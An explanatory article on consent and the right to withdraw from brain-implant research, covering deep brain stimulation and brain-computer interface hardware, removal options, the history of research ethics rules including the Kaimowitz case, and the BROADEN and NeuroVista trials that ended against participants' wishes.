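# Consent and the right to leave in brain-implant, enhancement and brain-emulation experiments

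## What leaving a brain-implant experiment involves

In a brain-implant experiment, surgeons place an electronic device in or against a volunteer's nervous system to test whether it is safe and effective. Research rules give every volunteer the right to stop at any time. Leaving a drug trial mostly means taking no more tablets, but a participant who leaves an implant trial still has the device in their body. Someone has to decide whether to remove it, who looks after it if it stays, and who pays in either case.

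Most of the evidence comes from medical research on people with Parkinson's disease, depression, epilepsy, chronic pain or paralysis. Consent and leaving are harder problems in two other kinds of experiment, enhancement and brain preservation. Enhancement uses a device to improve the abilities of a person who has no condition to treat. Brain preservation means fixing a brain with chemicals, or cooling it, at or near death so that its structure lasts. Some supporters of preservation hope the brain can later be scanned to build a whole brain emulation, which is a computer model that reproduces how that particular brain works.

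### The devices and their upkeep

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats an illness by sending electrical pulses to a chosen brain region. Surgeons pass leads, which are thin wires with electrodes at the tip, through the skull into that region. Extension cables under the skin connect the leads to a pulse generator, a sealed case that holds the battery and electronics and usually sits in the chest. A clinician adjusts the pulses with an external device called a programmer.

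Batteries run down, and changing one usually means another operation and another chance of infection, as *The ethics of explantation* (Hansson, 2021) points out. Wires can also break. *Managing Lead Fractures in Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders* reports fractures in 5.23% of patients at one national centre over ten years. Sometimes the skin over the generator wears through. *Hardware-Related Skin Erosion in Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Zeppa, Fraccalvieri and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who had repeated operations for this, the last of them an attempt to cover the generator with a flap of chest muscle.

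A spinal cord stimulator uses similar equipment, but its leads lie over the spinal cord and its generator sits in the lower back, buttock or abdomen. It is usually used to reduce chronic pain. Much of the evidence on removal comes from these stimulators, although they aren't brain implants.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer or other machine. The electrodes may pierce the cortex, rest on its surface or sit inside a vein. *Brain-computer interface*, an overview for clinicians, describes two contrasting designs. The NeuroPort array has 96 microelectrodes that go into the cortex. The Stentrode carries 16 electrodes on a self-expanding stent in a large vein near the motor cortex. A lead runs from the stent down through the jugular vein to a receiver under the skin below the collarbone.

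BCIs need more kinds of upkeep than stimulators do. The software that decodes the signals needs recalibrating as they drift. Some systems also have a connector that passes through the skin. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reports that irritation and skin changes around the surgical site accounted for 35 of 68 device-related problems in BrainGate, a long-running US trial of such a system. A BCI may also depend on several companies and a caregiver, any of whom can drop out. BCI guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that one company may make the electrodes, a second the signal processing and a third the machine under control, and that home use may require a caregiver who can attach the external parts and start the system.

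### Who answers for what

The sponsor is the company or institution that starts a trial and is responsible for it, often the maker of the device. The investigator runs the study at a given site, and the hospital supplies the operating theatre and staff. The participant's health insurer pays for ordinary care and may refuse to cover anything experimental. Before the study starts, it must be approved by an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US and a research ethics committee in Europe. A US board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and can require that participants be given more information than the regulations specify.

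Informed consent is a voluntary agreement by someone who understands what they are agreeing to. The FDA's guidance lists eight things researchers must tell every participant: what the study involves and how long it lasts, its risks, its possible benefits, the alternatives, the limits of confidentiality, any compensation for injury, whom to contact, and the freedom to refuse or stop without penalty. Researchers must disclose six more items only "when appropriate", which means when the ethics board thinks they would matter to someone deciding whether to join. These include the consequences of withdrawing and any extra costs to the participant. Both seem clearly relevant to someone considering an implant trial, but the regulation leaves that judgment to the board.

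Volunteers can withdraw without written notice, but the data gathered up to that day stay in the study. A sponsor may charge participants for an experimental device if the consent process discloses the charge. A consent form may also state that the hospital will not pay for treating injuries from the research. The FDA thinks it can be reasonable to advise people not to join if they do not expect to stay to the end.

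### Four endings for the implant

Deciding to leave a study is separate from deciding what happens to the implant. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026), written for researchers and ethics boards, lists four possibilities for the device: complete removal, partial removal, deactivation and continued use.

In a complete explantation, surgeons remove all the implanted hardware. The main risks are the operation itself and the effects of stopping treatment. There is no good estimate of the surgical risk. In *Complications After Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of 426 patients, 2.3% had bleeding in the brain and 0.7% had a bleed serious enough to need surgery, but those figures are for implanting electrodes. For removing brain-computer interfaces, Xing and colleagues found only sparse data and incomplete follow-up.

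Stopping treatment can be more dangerous than removing the device. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 100 studies, reports that a few people with Parkinson's disease went into severe crises after losing their stimulators. Their bodies could no longer regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and some nearly died in intensive care. One study in the review put the average cost of removing a deep brain stimulation (DBS) system at $12,729. Care for the illness the device was treating, and sometimes psychological support, adds continuing costs.

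Partial explantation leaves some hardware in the body, often the piece that is hardest to reach. Malinova, Jaskólski and colleagues (2021), in *Frameless x-ray-based lead re-implantation after partial hardware removal*, removed infected DBS systems except for the stretch of electrode inside the brain, which preserved the path for a new lead. The main risk comes from the remaining hardware, which can cause further problems and be an obstacle to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), because scanner safety depends on the exact combination of parts in the body. The continuing burden is therefore mostly follow-up and record-keeping for the rest of the person's life.

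Deactivation means switching the implant off and leaving it in place. The participant avoids an operation and may be able to resume treatment for a while. The main risk is that symptoms return, and losing stimulation can trigger a Parkinson's crisis even without surgery. Vooijs and colleagues cite two patients who had one after they could not afford to replace a failed stimulator. The ageing implant also stays in the body, and the participant still needs check-ups from someone who knows the device.

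Many people who benefit from an implant want to keep using it after the study, which is known as post-trial access. The main risk is that the device breaks and nobody will repair it, and the main cost is upkeep with no end date. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that insurers can refuse to cover a device's maintenance because it is still experimental. Manufacturers can also stop producing parts or software, or go out of business. Hansson discusses a depression trial in which participants who had improved could keep their stimulators only if they or a charitable donor paid. The project covered only removal or a rechargeable battery. According to the trial report he quotes, most sponsors don't pay for even that much.

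### Why implants come out

The review by Vooijs and colleagues is the broadest survey of why implants are removed. It counts studies rather than people, so its figures don't show what share of removals each reason accounts for. Medical complications appear as a reason in 83 of the 100 studies, including infection in 67. Hardware faults appear in 44, lack of benefit in 26, and changes in thinking or behaviour in 6. Seventy-seven of the studies were medical publications, mostly looking back over past cases, and they rarely recorded what the device users thought. Only seven concerned BCIs.

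The studies also used terms loosely. Only three defined explantation, and in 44 the word, or one close to it, could cover a repair, a battery change or a replacement system, so some of these people never left treatment. "Lack of benefit" sometimes described a success, where the tics or pain had gone and the patient no longer needed the device.

Counts of patients suggest that disappointment with the device leads to more removals than a count of surgical papers would imply, at least for spinal cord stimulators. In *Risk Factors Associated with Spinal Cord Stimulation Failure*, 25 of 108 patients had their stimulators removed. Nine had lost the effect, seven had unpleasant sensations, six asked for removal and five needed an MRI scan, with some giving more than one reason. In *Sustainability of Pain Reduction from Trial Stimulation to Long-Term Follow-Up*, 44 of 155 patients had the device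 removed, after about six years on average. Of the 21 removals examined closely, 17 were for inadequate pain relief and only two were for infection or a generator breaking through the skin. These patients were in ordinary care, so the figures describe the device better than they describe trial participants.

### Five senses of "irreversible"

Removing the device does not necessarily return a person to their original condition. An experiment can be hard to reverse in five ways, and a participant who avoids one may still face another.

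The surgical sense is the most obvious. Operations leave scar tissue, and parts may stay behind.

The neural sense concerns the brain's adaptation to the device, for which the evidence is thin. The Parkinson's crises hint at it, but the disease will also have advanced during the years of stimulation, and the two effects are hard to separate. Xing and colleagues describe five people with electrodes that stimulate the cortex to produce a sense of touch. Over two to ten years, the current they needed to feel anything rose by an average of 3.67 microamperes a year. Changes in the electrodes, the surrounding tissue or the brain's processing could each explain the rise.

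Psychological irreversibility means a lasting change in mood or sense of self caused by the implant or its removal. Vooijs and colleagues describe a woman whose stimulator had no effect on her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her much happier. She asked to keep it running. Another woman, in a depression trial, said that removing her implant would take away the treatment she felt was keeping her alive. Nobody knows how common such experiences are, because none of the 100 studies systematically assessed people's mental state before and after removal.

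Leaving can also be hard in practice because a person has built a life around the device or has lost access to something else because of it. A woman in Utrecht used a fully implanted BCI at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it eventually became unreliable, though her doctors found no technical fault, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation. Losing access to other options is less dramatic but probably more common. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that scar tissue can make people ineligible for later implants, and that hardware left in place can prevent them from getting newer devices or MRI scans.

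In the fifth sense, a procedure is irreversible because it ends the person's biological life. No stimulator or BCI trial is designed to do this, but brain preservation would do it if it began before death. The nearest medical parallel is a trial of a total artificial heart, though there it is removing the device that would end the person's life. Hansson observes that asking to leave such a trial and have the device out amounts to asking to die.

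### One participant, from consent to exit

Ellen, an invented participant, is 47 and joins a DBS trial because no drug has relieved her depression. The night before surgery, she can still leave by saying "I withdraw" and going home. After the operation, those words alone will not fully end her involvement. She has read the consent form carefully, but reading can only teach her so much. A real trial participant quoted in *Asking questions that matter* recalled having understood as much as they were going to "without being a part of it".

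In the fourth month, the skin over Ellen's generator becomes infected. Her consent form mentioned infection, but Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues do not think that signing it means she has already agreed to removal. They treat explantation as a distinct phase for which the team must ask for her consent again, and they hold that nobody may force the surgery on her. They also accept that a study may turn away people who say at the outset that they would refuse a medically necessary removal. The infection would need treatment even if Ellen withdrew from the study that week. Her doctors try antibiotics first, as several hospitals do for superficial infections, and she keeps the device.

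By month fourteen Ellen feels no better and the visits exhaust her, so she phones the investigator and quits. The questionnaires stop, but the stimulator is still running, which leaves the question of whether to turn it off, and whether to do so at once or gradually. If a sudden stop could do harm, the FDA requires the consent process to explain this in advance. Ellen has the stimulator turned down gradually. If her mood then sinks and she wants it back on, she will need a clinician with the right programming device, and the ones she knows work for the study she has just left.

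A few weeks later Ellen decides she wants the implant out. Hansson explains that removing an implant, unlike refusing a tablet, requires a new operation. Ellen has every right to end her treatment, but surgeons should not perform operations that harm their patients. He describes a woman who asked to have her cochlear implant removed because she wanted to belong more fully to Deaf culture. Her doctors offered to switch it off or take out only part of it. She declined both, and after long consultations they removed it, knowing that she could never have another. Ellen's surgeon similarly offers to remove the generator and cable but leave the leads in her brain. She accepts and signs a new consent form.

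Someone also has to pay for removal. Hansson argues that a trial that cannot afford to let people leave should not begin, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues say the same. He rejects the argument, made by a group of clinicians and ethicists, that researchers need not pay for removal if the expense would make the research unsustainable. The worry about cost is fair, since lifelong obligations could keep some studies from ever starting, but it is a reason to settle who pays in an exit plan before the first operation. Ellen's trial had no such plan, and her insurer declines to pay because the device was experimental.

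A person who leaves an experiment may still have two leads in her brain years later, when an accident damages her spinal cord and she asks about joining a brain-computer interface (BCI) trial. The FDA suggests that such trials consider excluding anyone whose medical records rule out an MRI scan, so someone has to find out exactly which model the leads are before anyone can tell her whether she is eligible.

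## 1947 to the 1990s: a right to stop, written before long-term brain implants were common

When Ellen phoned the investigator and quit, she used a right that goes back to 1947. That year, American judges at Nuremberg ruled in the trial of German doctors for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for acceptable research on people, which became *The Nuremberg Code*. The ninth allows a subject to end the experiment "if he has reached the physical or mental state" in which continuing seems impossible to him. The tenth requires the scientist to be prepared to stop at any stage if there is "probable cause to believe" that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

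The ninth point of the Nuremberg Code is narrower than the modern right to withdraw. Subjects judge for themselves whether they can go on, but they must have reached some sort of limit first, so the point doesn't clearly cover someone who has simply changed their mind. The tenth point assumes that stopping is the safe choice, which isn't always true of a stimulator for Parkinson's disease. The seventh point calls for adequate facilities to protect subjects from harm but sets no period for keeping them available.

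The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The declaration dropped the Nuremberg condition and provided that the subject or a guardian should be "free to withdraw permission for research to be continued" at any time. This provision was in the part on research with no therapeutic purpose, so patients whose doctors combined research with treatment had a weaker claim to it. The 1975 revision extended the freedom to withdraw to research in general, and the association has revised the text several times since, most recently in 2024. In the 1964 and 1975 versions, withdrawing meant that the research stopped, but neither version specified what doctors owed the person afterwards.

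### Electrodes and psychosurgery

Brain electrodes were already complicating the right to stop. In the 1950s José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, put radio-equipped electrodes into animals and people. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) describes how he halted aggression in bulls and, more controversially, treated it in patients. Whoever holds the transmitter for such a device decides when the stimulation starts and ends.

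Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, also implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients. In 1972 he and his colleague Charles Moan described a man who could trigger the current himself. The man protested when they disconnected him, so a right to stop would not have helped him.

Many more people had psychosurgery, meaning brain operations intended to change behaviour or emotions. In 1974 Congress set up a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects and told it to investigate the practice. The Commission's report, which appeared in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), gives an estimate of 40,000 lobotomies in the United States, most of them in the decade after 1945. Reports of side effects and the arrival of psychiatric drugs then sharply reduced the number of operations. In the 1960s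 surgeons began making much smaller cuts at precise targets, and by the early 1970s they were doing roughly 400 such operations a year.

Most of these patients could not have used a right to withdraw from research, because they were not officially research subjects. Surgeons operated on them in ordinary practice, with no research protocol or review. Heath and others thought psychosurgery should count as experimental, so that the protections for research subjects would apply, while other surgeons considered it accepted treatment.

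People disagreed about whether psychosurgery's permanence set it apart from other treatments. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin and the psychologist Stephan Chorover argued that the risks were high because nobody could undo the operation. The philosopher Robert Neville accepted that destroying brain tissue is irreversible, but said that psychoanalysis changes people more profoundly and that drugs affect far more of them. Others added that years of medication or electroshock might also do permanent damage. So irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish surgery from other treatments, and a rule based on it would need to specify what cannot be reversed.

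### Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health

In January 1955 a Michigan court committed a man to Ionia State Hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He was accused of killing and then raping a student nurse at another hospital where he was a patient, but was never tried for it. The Wayne County Circuit Court judges called him John Doe in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973).

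In 1972 two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, obtained state money to compare two ways of reducing aggression in 24 men with Doe's legal status. One was surgery on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in emotion, and the other was a drug that acts on male hormones. They found only one suitable candidate for the surgery, Doe, who had by then spent more than 17 years at Ionia.

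The consent form Doe signed that October described an operation in stages. Surgeons would first place fine wires in his brain, record its activity, and pass weak currents through the wires to look for spots that set off violence. If they found a small abnormal area, they would destroy it with current. They would cut out a larger one if they thought they could do so without side effects. If they found nothing significant, "the wires will simply be withdrawn". The risks listed were infection, bleeding, paralysis, trouble with speech and thinking, and death. The form included nothing about what Doe could do if he changed his mind before the wires went in or while they were in place.

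Doe's parents also signed, though they later testified that they had agreed only to the wires. Two three-person committees approved the plan. One reviewed the science, and the other, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, reviewed Doe's consent.

The surgeons planned to insert the wires on about 15 January 1973. Early that month Gabe Kaimowitz, a lawyer at Michigan Legal Services, learned of the plan, told the *Detroit Free Press* and went to court. According to Jay Alexander Gold's law review note on the case, nobody in the United States had legally challenged psychosurgery before that year. The state cut off the funding and the doctors dropped the study. In March the judges ruled Doe's detention unconstitutional and ordered his release, although The Harvard Crimson's *The Brain on Trial* reported that he did not feel ready to leave and continued treatment at another state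 hospital. The judges ruled on consent anyway, because the state could still revive the experiment.

The judges held that consent must be competent, informed and voluntary, and that a detained patient's consent to this operation met none of these requirements. They based their finding on competence on the effects of long confinement. Staff had made nearly every decision for Doe for 17 years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. His consent could not be informed because the effects of the surgery were too uncertain for anyone to tell him what he was agreeing to. Operations on the amygdala had sometimes made people angrier.

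The strongest argument was that Doe's consent was not voluntary. Small things like a lamp in his room or a picnic with his family depended on pleasing his doctors, and his release might too. He said he had consented partly to show that he was cooperative. The defence replied that 13 other Ionia patients had refused the surgery in writing, which showed that refusing was possible. The judges were not persuaded because they had seen no evidence that anyone had tried to get those men to agree.

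Doe's own change of mind is better evidence. On 12 January, while he was in the clinic waiting for surgeons to implant wires in his brain, he told a member of the committee reviewing his consent that he would want psychosurgery even if he were free, provided tests showed it would help. Once released, he withdrew his consent completely. This is a single case, and a widely publicised lawsuit came between the two answers, so we can't tell how much of the change came from his release. But if the surgeons had kept to their schedule, they would have implanted the wires, and perhaps removed part of his brain, before he was released and withdrew his consent.

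The judges also called brain surgery "always irreversible", because any intrusion destroys cells that do not grow back. By that standard, implanting the wires was irreversible too, and the form was wrong to suggest that surgeons could pull them out and leave Doe as he had been. But the standard is so strict that it would put a stimulator that a clinician can switch off in the same category as a lobotomy.

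Finally, the judges argued on constitutional grounds that freedom of speech must include the freedom to generate ideas, and that the right to privacy must cover the mind. They reasoned that an operation that dulled memory and emotion would infringe both, so the state could not accept a detained patient's consent to it. Legal commentators were sceptical, because they thought the constitution protects a competent person's right to choose, including the right to consent to such an operation.

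The ruling came from a county trial court and covered only experimental psychosurgery on detained patients. The judges said that such patients could still consent to accepted brain surgery, and might one day be able to consent to this operation if it stopped being experimental. They did not say how anyone could leave an experiment after surgery.

In California, the appeal judges in *Aden v. Younger* (1976) called the Michigan decision "instructive and persuasive" but ruled that the state could require a committee to approve psychosurgery, even for a competent patient who was not detained, because the surgery was experimental and intrusive. They rejected the same requirement for electroshock in competent patients. California's revised law also made surgeons wait at least 72 hours after written consent, so patients had a short time to reconsider.

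### What the National Commission concluded

The Commission defined psychosurgery to include implanting electrodes or directly stimulating the brain when the main aim was to change behaviour or emotions, but excluded treatment for movement disorders. Under that definition, Ellen's depression trial would have counted as psychosurgery, but a Parkinson's trial with much the same hardware would not.

For the Commission, two independent teams examined 61 adults who had undergone surgery between 1965 and 1975. More than half had improved significantly, and a few were worse. The teams found no significant neurological or psychological impairment attributable to the surgery. In one team's group of 27 patients, 14 had very good results and seven improved moderately.

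These findings weakened the case for a ban, but they were preliminary. The patients, all of them white, came from only four surgeons, who had to agree to cooperate. The team had not tested most of the patients before surgery. One group did worse than its controls on a test of switching between categories, and three patients with no history of seizures had them after surgery. All four procedures destroyed tissue, so the findings provide little evidence about living with an electrode for years.

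In *Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, the lawyer George Annas argued that the Commission could reach its favourable result only by counting operations for pain, which were much less controversial. His objection has some merit. Eleven of the 34 patients in the larger study had persistent pain as their main complaint, and nine of those got complete or nearly complete relief. But the other study consisted mainly of people with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and most of them improved too.

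The Commission recommended allowing psychosurgery under close supervision. An ethics board would check the surgeon's competence, the patient's suitability and the patient's consent. For prisoners, people detained in mental hospitals and others who might be unable to consent, a national advisory board would also have to find that the procedure had shown some benefit, and a court would have to approve. No adult could have surgery over their objection, even if a guardian agreed.

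In this, the Commission deliberately departed from *Kaimowitz*. It agreed that institutions weaken people's ability to choose, but thought it unfair to deny every detained patient a treatment that might help. Patricia King, a law professor on the Commission, dissented in part. She wanted court review for voluntary patients in institutions too, because the Commission had no data showing that they were freer than the others.

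The government accepted only part of the Commission's recommendations. In its *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare concluded that it had no clear authority over private surgeons, who did virtually all psychosurgery. It proposed a voluntary committee of professional bodies. It planned stricter rules than the Commission's for federally supported operations, banning them for prisoners, children, and patients who were detained or could not consent.

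Almost all of these safeguards apply before the operation. The Commission also wanted doctors to examine patients afterwards and report the results to a national register, which would have helped future patients decide whether to have the operation. It made no recommendation about who should remove an electrode or look after one left in place.

### What the US rules require and leave out

The current US consent rules date from the same period. The FDA's rule, which covers trials of experimental devices, dates from January 1981. Long-term implants in the nervous system already existed by then, including a cochlear implant that William House placed in 1969, but according to Saver and Saver the FDA did not clear deep brain stimulation until 1997.

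A parallel rule, 45 CFR 46.116, applies to federally funded research. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists its disclosures on costs, withdrawal and termination by the investigator in paragraph (b). They are now in paragraph (c), as UNC Charlotte's *Requirements Elements of Informed Consent* (2023) shows. The FDA's version is 21 CFR 50.25, and the eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* gives its text as of June 2026.

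The consent rule requires researchers to tell every participant that they may stop "at any time without penalty or loss of benefits" to which they are "otherwise entitled". This goes well beyond the Nuremberg Code, since participants need no reason and don't have to feel unable to continue. But nothing in the rule entitles anyone to a new implant battery, so a participant who leaves and has to buy one has not lost a benefit in the rule's sense.

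When a board requires researchers to explain the consequences of withdrawing, the researchers must also describe the "procedures for orderly termination of participation", which is the closest the rule comes to an exit plan. An ethics board could read this as covering who will switch off the device, who will remove it and who will pay. But the rule does not mention removing implants, and a sponsor could comply by telling participants that they will have to arrange and pay for surgery themselves. Similarly, the disclosure of "additional costs" need not include a promise to cover them.

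Another disclosure covers the "anticipated circumstances" in which the investigator may end someone's participation without their consent. The FDA advises that simply saying this could happen at any time is not enough. Its examples of such circumstances are repeatedly missing visits, ignoring the device instructions, meeting the study's criteria for stopping, and the research site withdrawing from the study. It also wants investigators to explain the decision, discuss other options and, where appropriate, plan follow-up.

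Those examples don't include a company running out of money or dropping a product. A careful board might still insist that this risk be disclosed, particularly when the sponsor is a start-up with a year's funding. But the wording fits this case poorly because it describes an investigator removing one person from a study, whereas a business failure ends the study for everyone and may also end the supply of parts.

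The rule is also tied to the study in smaller ways. Researchers must state how long participation will last, but not how long the device will last. They must pass on significant new findings that emerge "during the course of the research", which does not clearly include a fault discovered three years after the last visit. The rule forbids consent forms that release a sponsor from liability for negligence. That helps someone who can prove negligence, but a company can close without having been negligent.

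The rule requires little beyond disclosure, so a trial that pays for removing the implant and one that pays for nothing can both comply. There is a reasonable case for keeping it general, because it has to cover blood-pressure tablets as well as brain implants. Review boards can ask for more, though their influence fades once the trial ends.

### A tablet and an implant

The early codes and the US rules are easiest to apply when stopping the experiment returns the person to roughly where they were before it. They therefore fit someone taking an experimental tablet for depression better than someone with an experimental stimulator implanted to treat it.

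| | Tablet trial | Implant trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping treatment | The participant takes no more tablets, or tapers the dose with a doctor's advice | A clinician may have to turn the stimulation down or off |
| What remains in the body | Traces of the drug for a while, and any lasting side effects | The hardware, unless surgeons remove it, and scar tissue even if they do |
| Costs after leaving | Care for the depression and any side effects | The same care, plus check-ups and possibly repairs or surgery |
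| If the sponsor closes | The supply of tablets ends | Parts, software and expert help may disappear while the device stays in place |

The assumption doesn't always hold for the tablet, since some drugs cause harm when people stop them suddenly, and the illness may have progressed during the trial. It sometimes holds for the implant, as some people switch a stimulator off and have no further trouble. The bigger difference is that a person on tablets can usually leave without anyone's help, while a person with a stimulator often needs help that the right to discontinue does not oblige anyone to give.

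The right to stop is even less help to a participant who wants to stay in a trial. If a sponsor ends a tablet trial and a stimulator trial early, even though both treatments work, the participant taking tablets runs out and has to look for another drug. The participant with the stimulator still has a working device in her chest, but nobody has agreed to replace its battery.

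## 2008 to 2013: two trials that ended against participants' wishes

In 2013 two companies gave up on experimental brain implants that some participants badly wanted to keep. St. Jude Medical, an American firm best known for pacemakers, stopped a trial of DBS for severe depression. NeuroVista, a start-up whose implant warned people of epileptic seizures, ran out of money.

### BROADEN

The neurologist Helen Mayberg thought that a small region deep in the front of the brain, Brodmann area 25, was overactive in severe depression and that steady stimulation might calm it. Between 2003 and 2006 she tried this on 20 people whom no other treatment had helped. According to the journalist David Dobbs's article *A Scrapped Clinical Trial Shows How a Drug Might Work* in The Wire Science, most of their depression scores fell by about half, and more than a third of them were no longer depressed. But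 the patients knew they were getting the treatment, and Mayberg part-owned a patent on it. St. Jude, which made the stimulators, set up a larger and stricter trial, called BROADEN, to seek FDA approval.

Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues reported the results in *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017). St. Jude planned to enrol 201 people at up to 20 hospitals. Candidates had to be in a depressive episode that had lasted at least a year, and at least four treatments had to have failed. By late 2012, 128 people had signed consent forms, and surgeons at 13 hospitals had implanted stimulators in 90 of them. About two weeks after surgery, a computer program assigned 60 people to real stimulation and 30 to sham stimulation, in which a clinician pretended to program a device that stayed off. Only the clinician who programmed the devices at each hospital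 knew who was in which group. After six months, everyone got real stimulation.

Participants counted as responders if their depression score, averaged over months four to six, had fallen by at least 40% and their general functioning had not worsened. Twelve of the 60 people who received stimulation responded (20%), as did five of the 30 who received sham stimulation (17%). That difference is far too small to be evidence that the device worked. Twenty-eight participants had serious medical problems during the trial, and the investigators attributed the problems of seven of them to the device or the surgery.

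The FDA had required a futility analysis once at least 75 participants had reached the six-month point. Statisticians simulated the rest of the trial 5,000 times and counted how often it succeeded. St. Jude would have had to stop if fewer than 10% of the simulations had succeeded. About 17% did, so the company could have continued, but the protocol also let it stop at its own discretion, and it did so in 2013. The first public report, Neurotech Reports' *Depressing Innovation* (2013), stated that St. Jude had "failed a futility analysis", which wrongly suggested that the trial had missed the FDA's threshold. A company spokesman later told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that St. Jude had stopped because of "a low probability for future success" and not because of safety. Cost may also have mattered, since Dobbs puts the price of a DBS procedure at more than $100,000.

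Then more participants got better. According to Dobbs, half of those who had real stimulation from the start were responders after two years, and 31% were in remission, with few or no symptoms. Abbott, which bought St. Jude in 2017, gave a remission rate of 26% for all participants in a statement that Fair360 republished. By the two-year point, nobody was on sham stimulation, doctors could change people's drugs and settings, and some of those who were doing badly had left. Holtzheimer and colleagues also found that the people who started on sham showed no significant benefit after six months of real stimulation. So the two-year figures can't overturn the six-month result, though they are high for people who had been ill for so long.

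Crowell and colleagues followed 28 people in a separate trial for four to eight years, also without a long-term comparison group (*Long-Term Outcomes of Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, 2019). But when a stimulator broke or its battery ran down, the person's depression slowly returned, according to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Deep-Brain Stimulation Showed Multi-Year Effectiveness in Severely Depressed, Treatment-Resistant Patients*. If those people didn't know the device had stopped, expectation can't explain the relapse. So stimulation may help some people even though this couldn't be shown in BROADEN. Researchers are still testing it, and half the participants improved in another trial that had no sham group (Medical Xpress, *Deep brain stimulation succeeds for 1 in 2 patients*, 2025).

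### What St. Jude paid for

Forty-four BROADEN participants asked to keep their stimulators. Thirty-seven of the 90 eventually had theirs removed, and Dobbs reports that they included most of the people who had felt no benefit.

The consent form gave participants little to rely on. The form given to Steve Ogburn, an architect who received his implant at Stanford in November 2012, promised free care for anything connected with the study, including complications. That promise would lapse when the FDA approved or rejected the device, or when the company "discontinues this study", whichever happened first, so St. Jude could end its obligation by ending the trial.

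In practice the company did more than that. Dobbs writes that St. Jude and then Abbott kept paying for participants' care, for removal if they wanted it, and for data collection until everyone had reached two years. *Regulating Posttrial Access to In-Dwelling Class III Neural Devices* (2022), a chapter co-written by the doctor and ethicist Joseph Fins, describes less generous terms in a depression trial that is evidently BROADEN. It reports that the sponsor agreed to pay for removal and batteries, but people who kept the device had to pay for later maintenance and care themselves.

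Both accounts could be true, but of different years. In June 2015 Mustafa Husain, the lead psychiatrist in Dallas, told Mad in America that follow-up would probably finish within a month or two. His centre would then send its programming equipment to the patients' local doctors, who would bill the patients' insurers. In 2017 a company representative told the website that Abbott "provides device support for all patients implanted with our system". It is unclear from this who pays for an operation. The website put the cost of replacing a generator at about $14,000, and even rechargeable generators needed replacing every five to seven years.

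As St. Jude prepared to end the follow-up, it offered every participant free removal of the device. This was fair to people who wanted it out, but awkward for anyone who was doing well and had no savings, because they had to choose between a free operation now and bills of unknown size later.

A lawyer whom the website calls Jim took the offer. His first consent form had described DBS as reversible because surgeons could take the implant out, but the form for the follow-up study warned that "in some cases the device is not removable". Surgeons had scheduled an hour and a half for the operation, but it took four hours, partly because bone had grown around the fittings in his skull. Another participant, Rich, switched his stimulator off after a serious episode of self-harm that he blamed on it, and asked for different settings. The study team offered only to change the voltage or take the device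 out. Although the device had never helped him, Rich refused removal for more than a year because it was "the only hope I had left". These interviews were with people who had done badly, so they can't show how common such experiences were.

### NeuroVista and Rita Leggett

NeuroVista's implant was designed to warn people with epilepsy about seizures, not to treat the condition. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a unit in the chest sent the signals to a small external device. Coloured lights on the device showed whether a seizure was unlikely, possible or likely. The Melbourne neurologist Mark Cook led the first human trial, which had 15 participants, and published the results with his colleagues in The Lancet Neurology in 2013. For ten participants, the software predicted seizures well enough for the team to switch the warnings on. In the recorded data, its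 high-risk signal came before 65% to 100% of their seizures, depending on the person. However, the group showed no significant change on standard measures of clinical benefit after four months.

Christine Kenneally's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* tells the story of Rita Leggett, an Australian participant who had lived with severe epilepsy since early childhood. Leggett first carried the external device on a shoulder strap, which bothered her, and then in a belt holster. She kept a diary of her seizures while laboratory computers used her brain signals to build an algorithm just for her. The participants' early signals were so strange that the researchers nearly abandoned the trial, until they realised that the brain was reacting to the surgery. Once the device could warn her of a seizure, Leggett had time to take medicine or get somewhere safe. She grew more confident and came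 to feel that she and the device were one.

In 2013 she learned that NeuroVista had failed to raise more money and that her implant would have to be removed. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it, but they did not succeed. She was the last participant to give up her implant. Vooijs and colleagues mention participants who were willing to take out second mortgages to keep a device, so hers may not be the only such offer.

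Accounts differ on how much choice she had. Jessica Hamzelou wrote in MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the participants were advised to have their implants removed, but also that Leggett's was removed very much against her will. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and Cook himself went further in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), treating the removal as a possible violation of her rights.

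These descriptions may all be accurate. Surgeons don't normally operate on a competent adult who refuses, so Leggett presumably consented to the removal, but her alternative was to keep a device that nobody would maintain. She may also have accepted when she joined, before she had used the implant, that it would be temporary, as people in early trials often do.

### The human rights argument and the safety case

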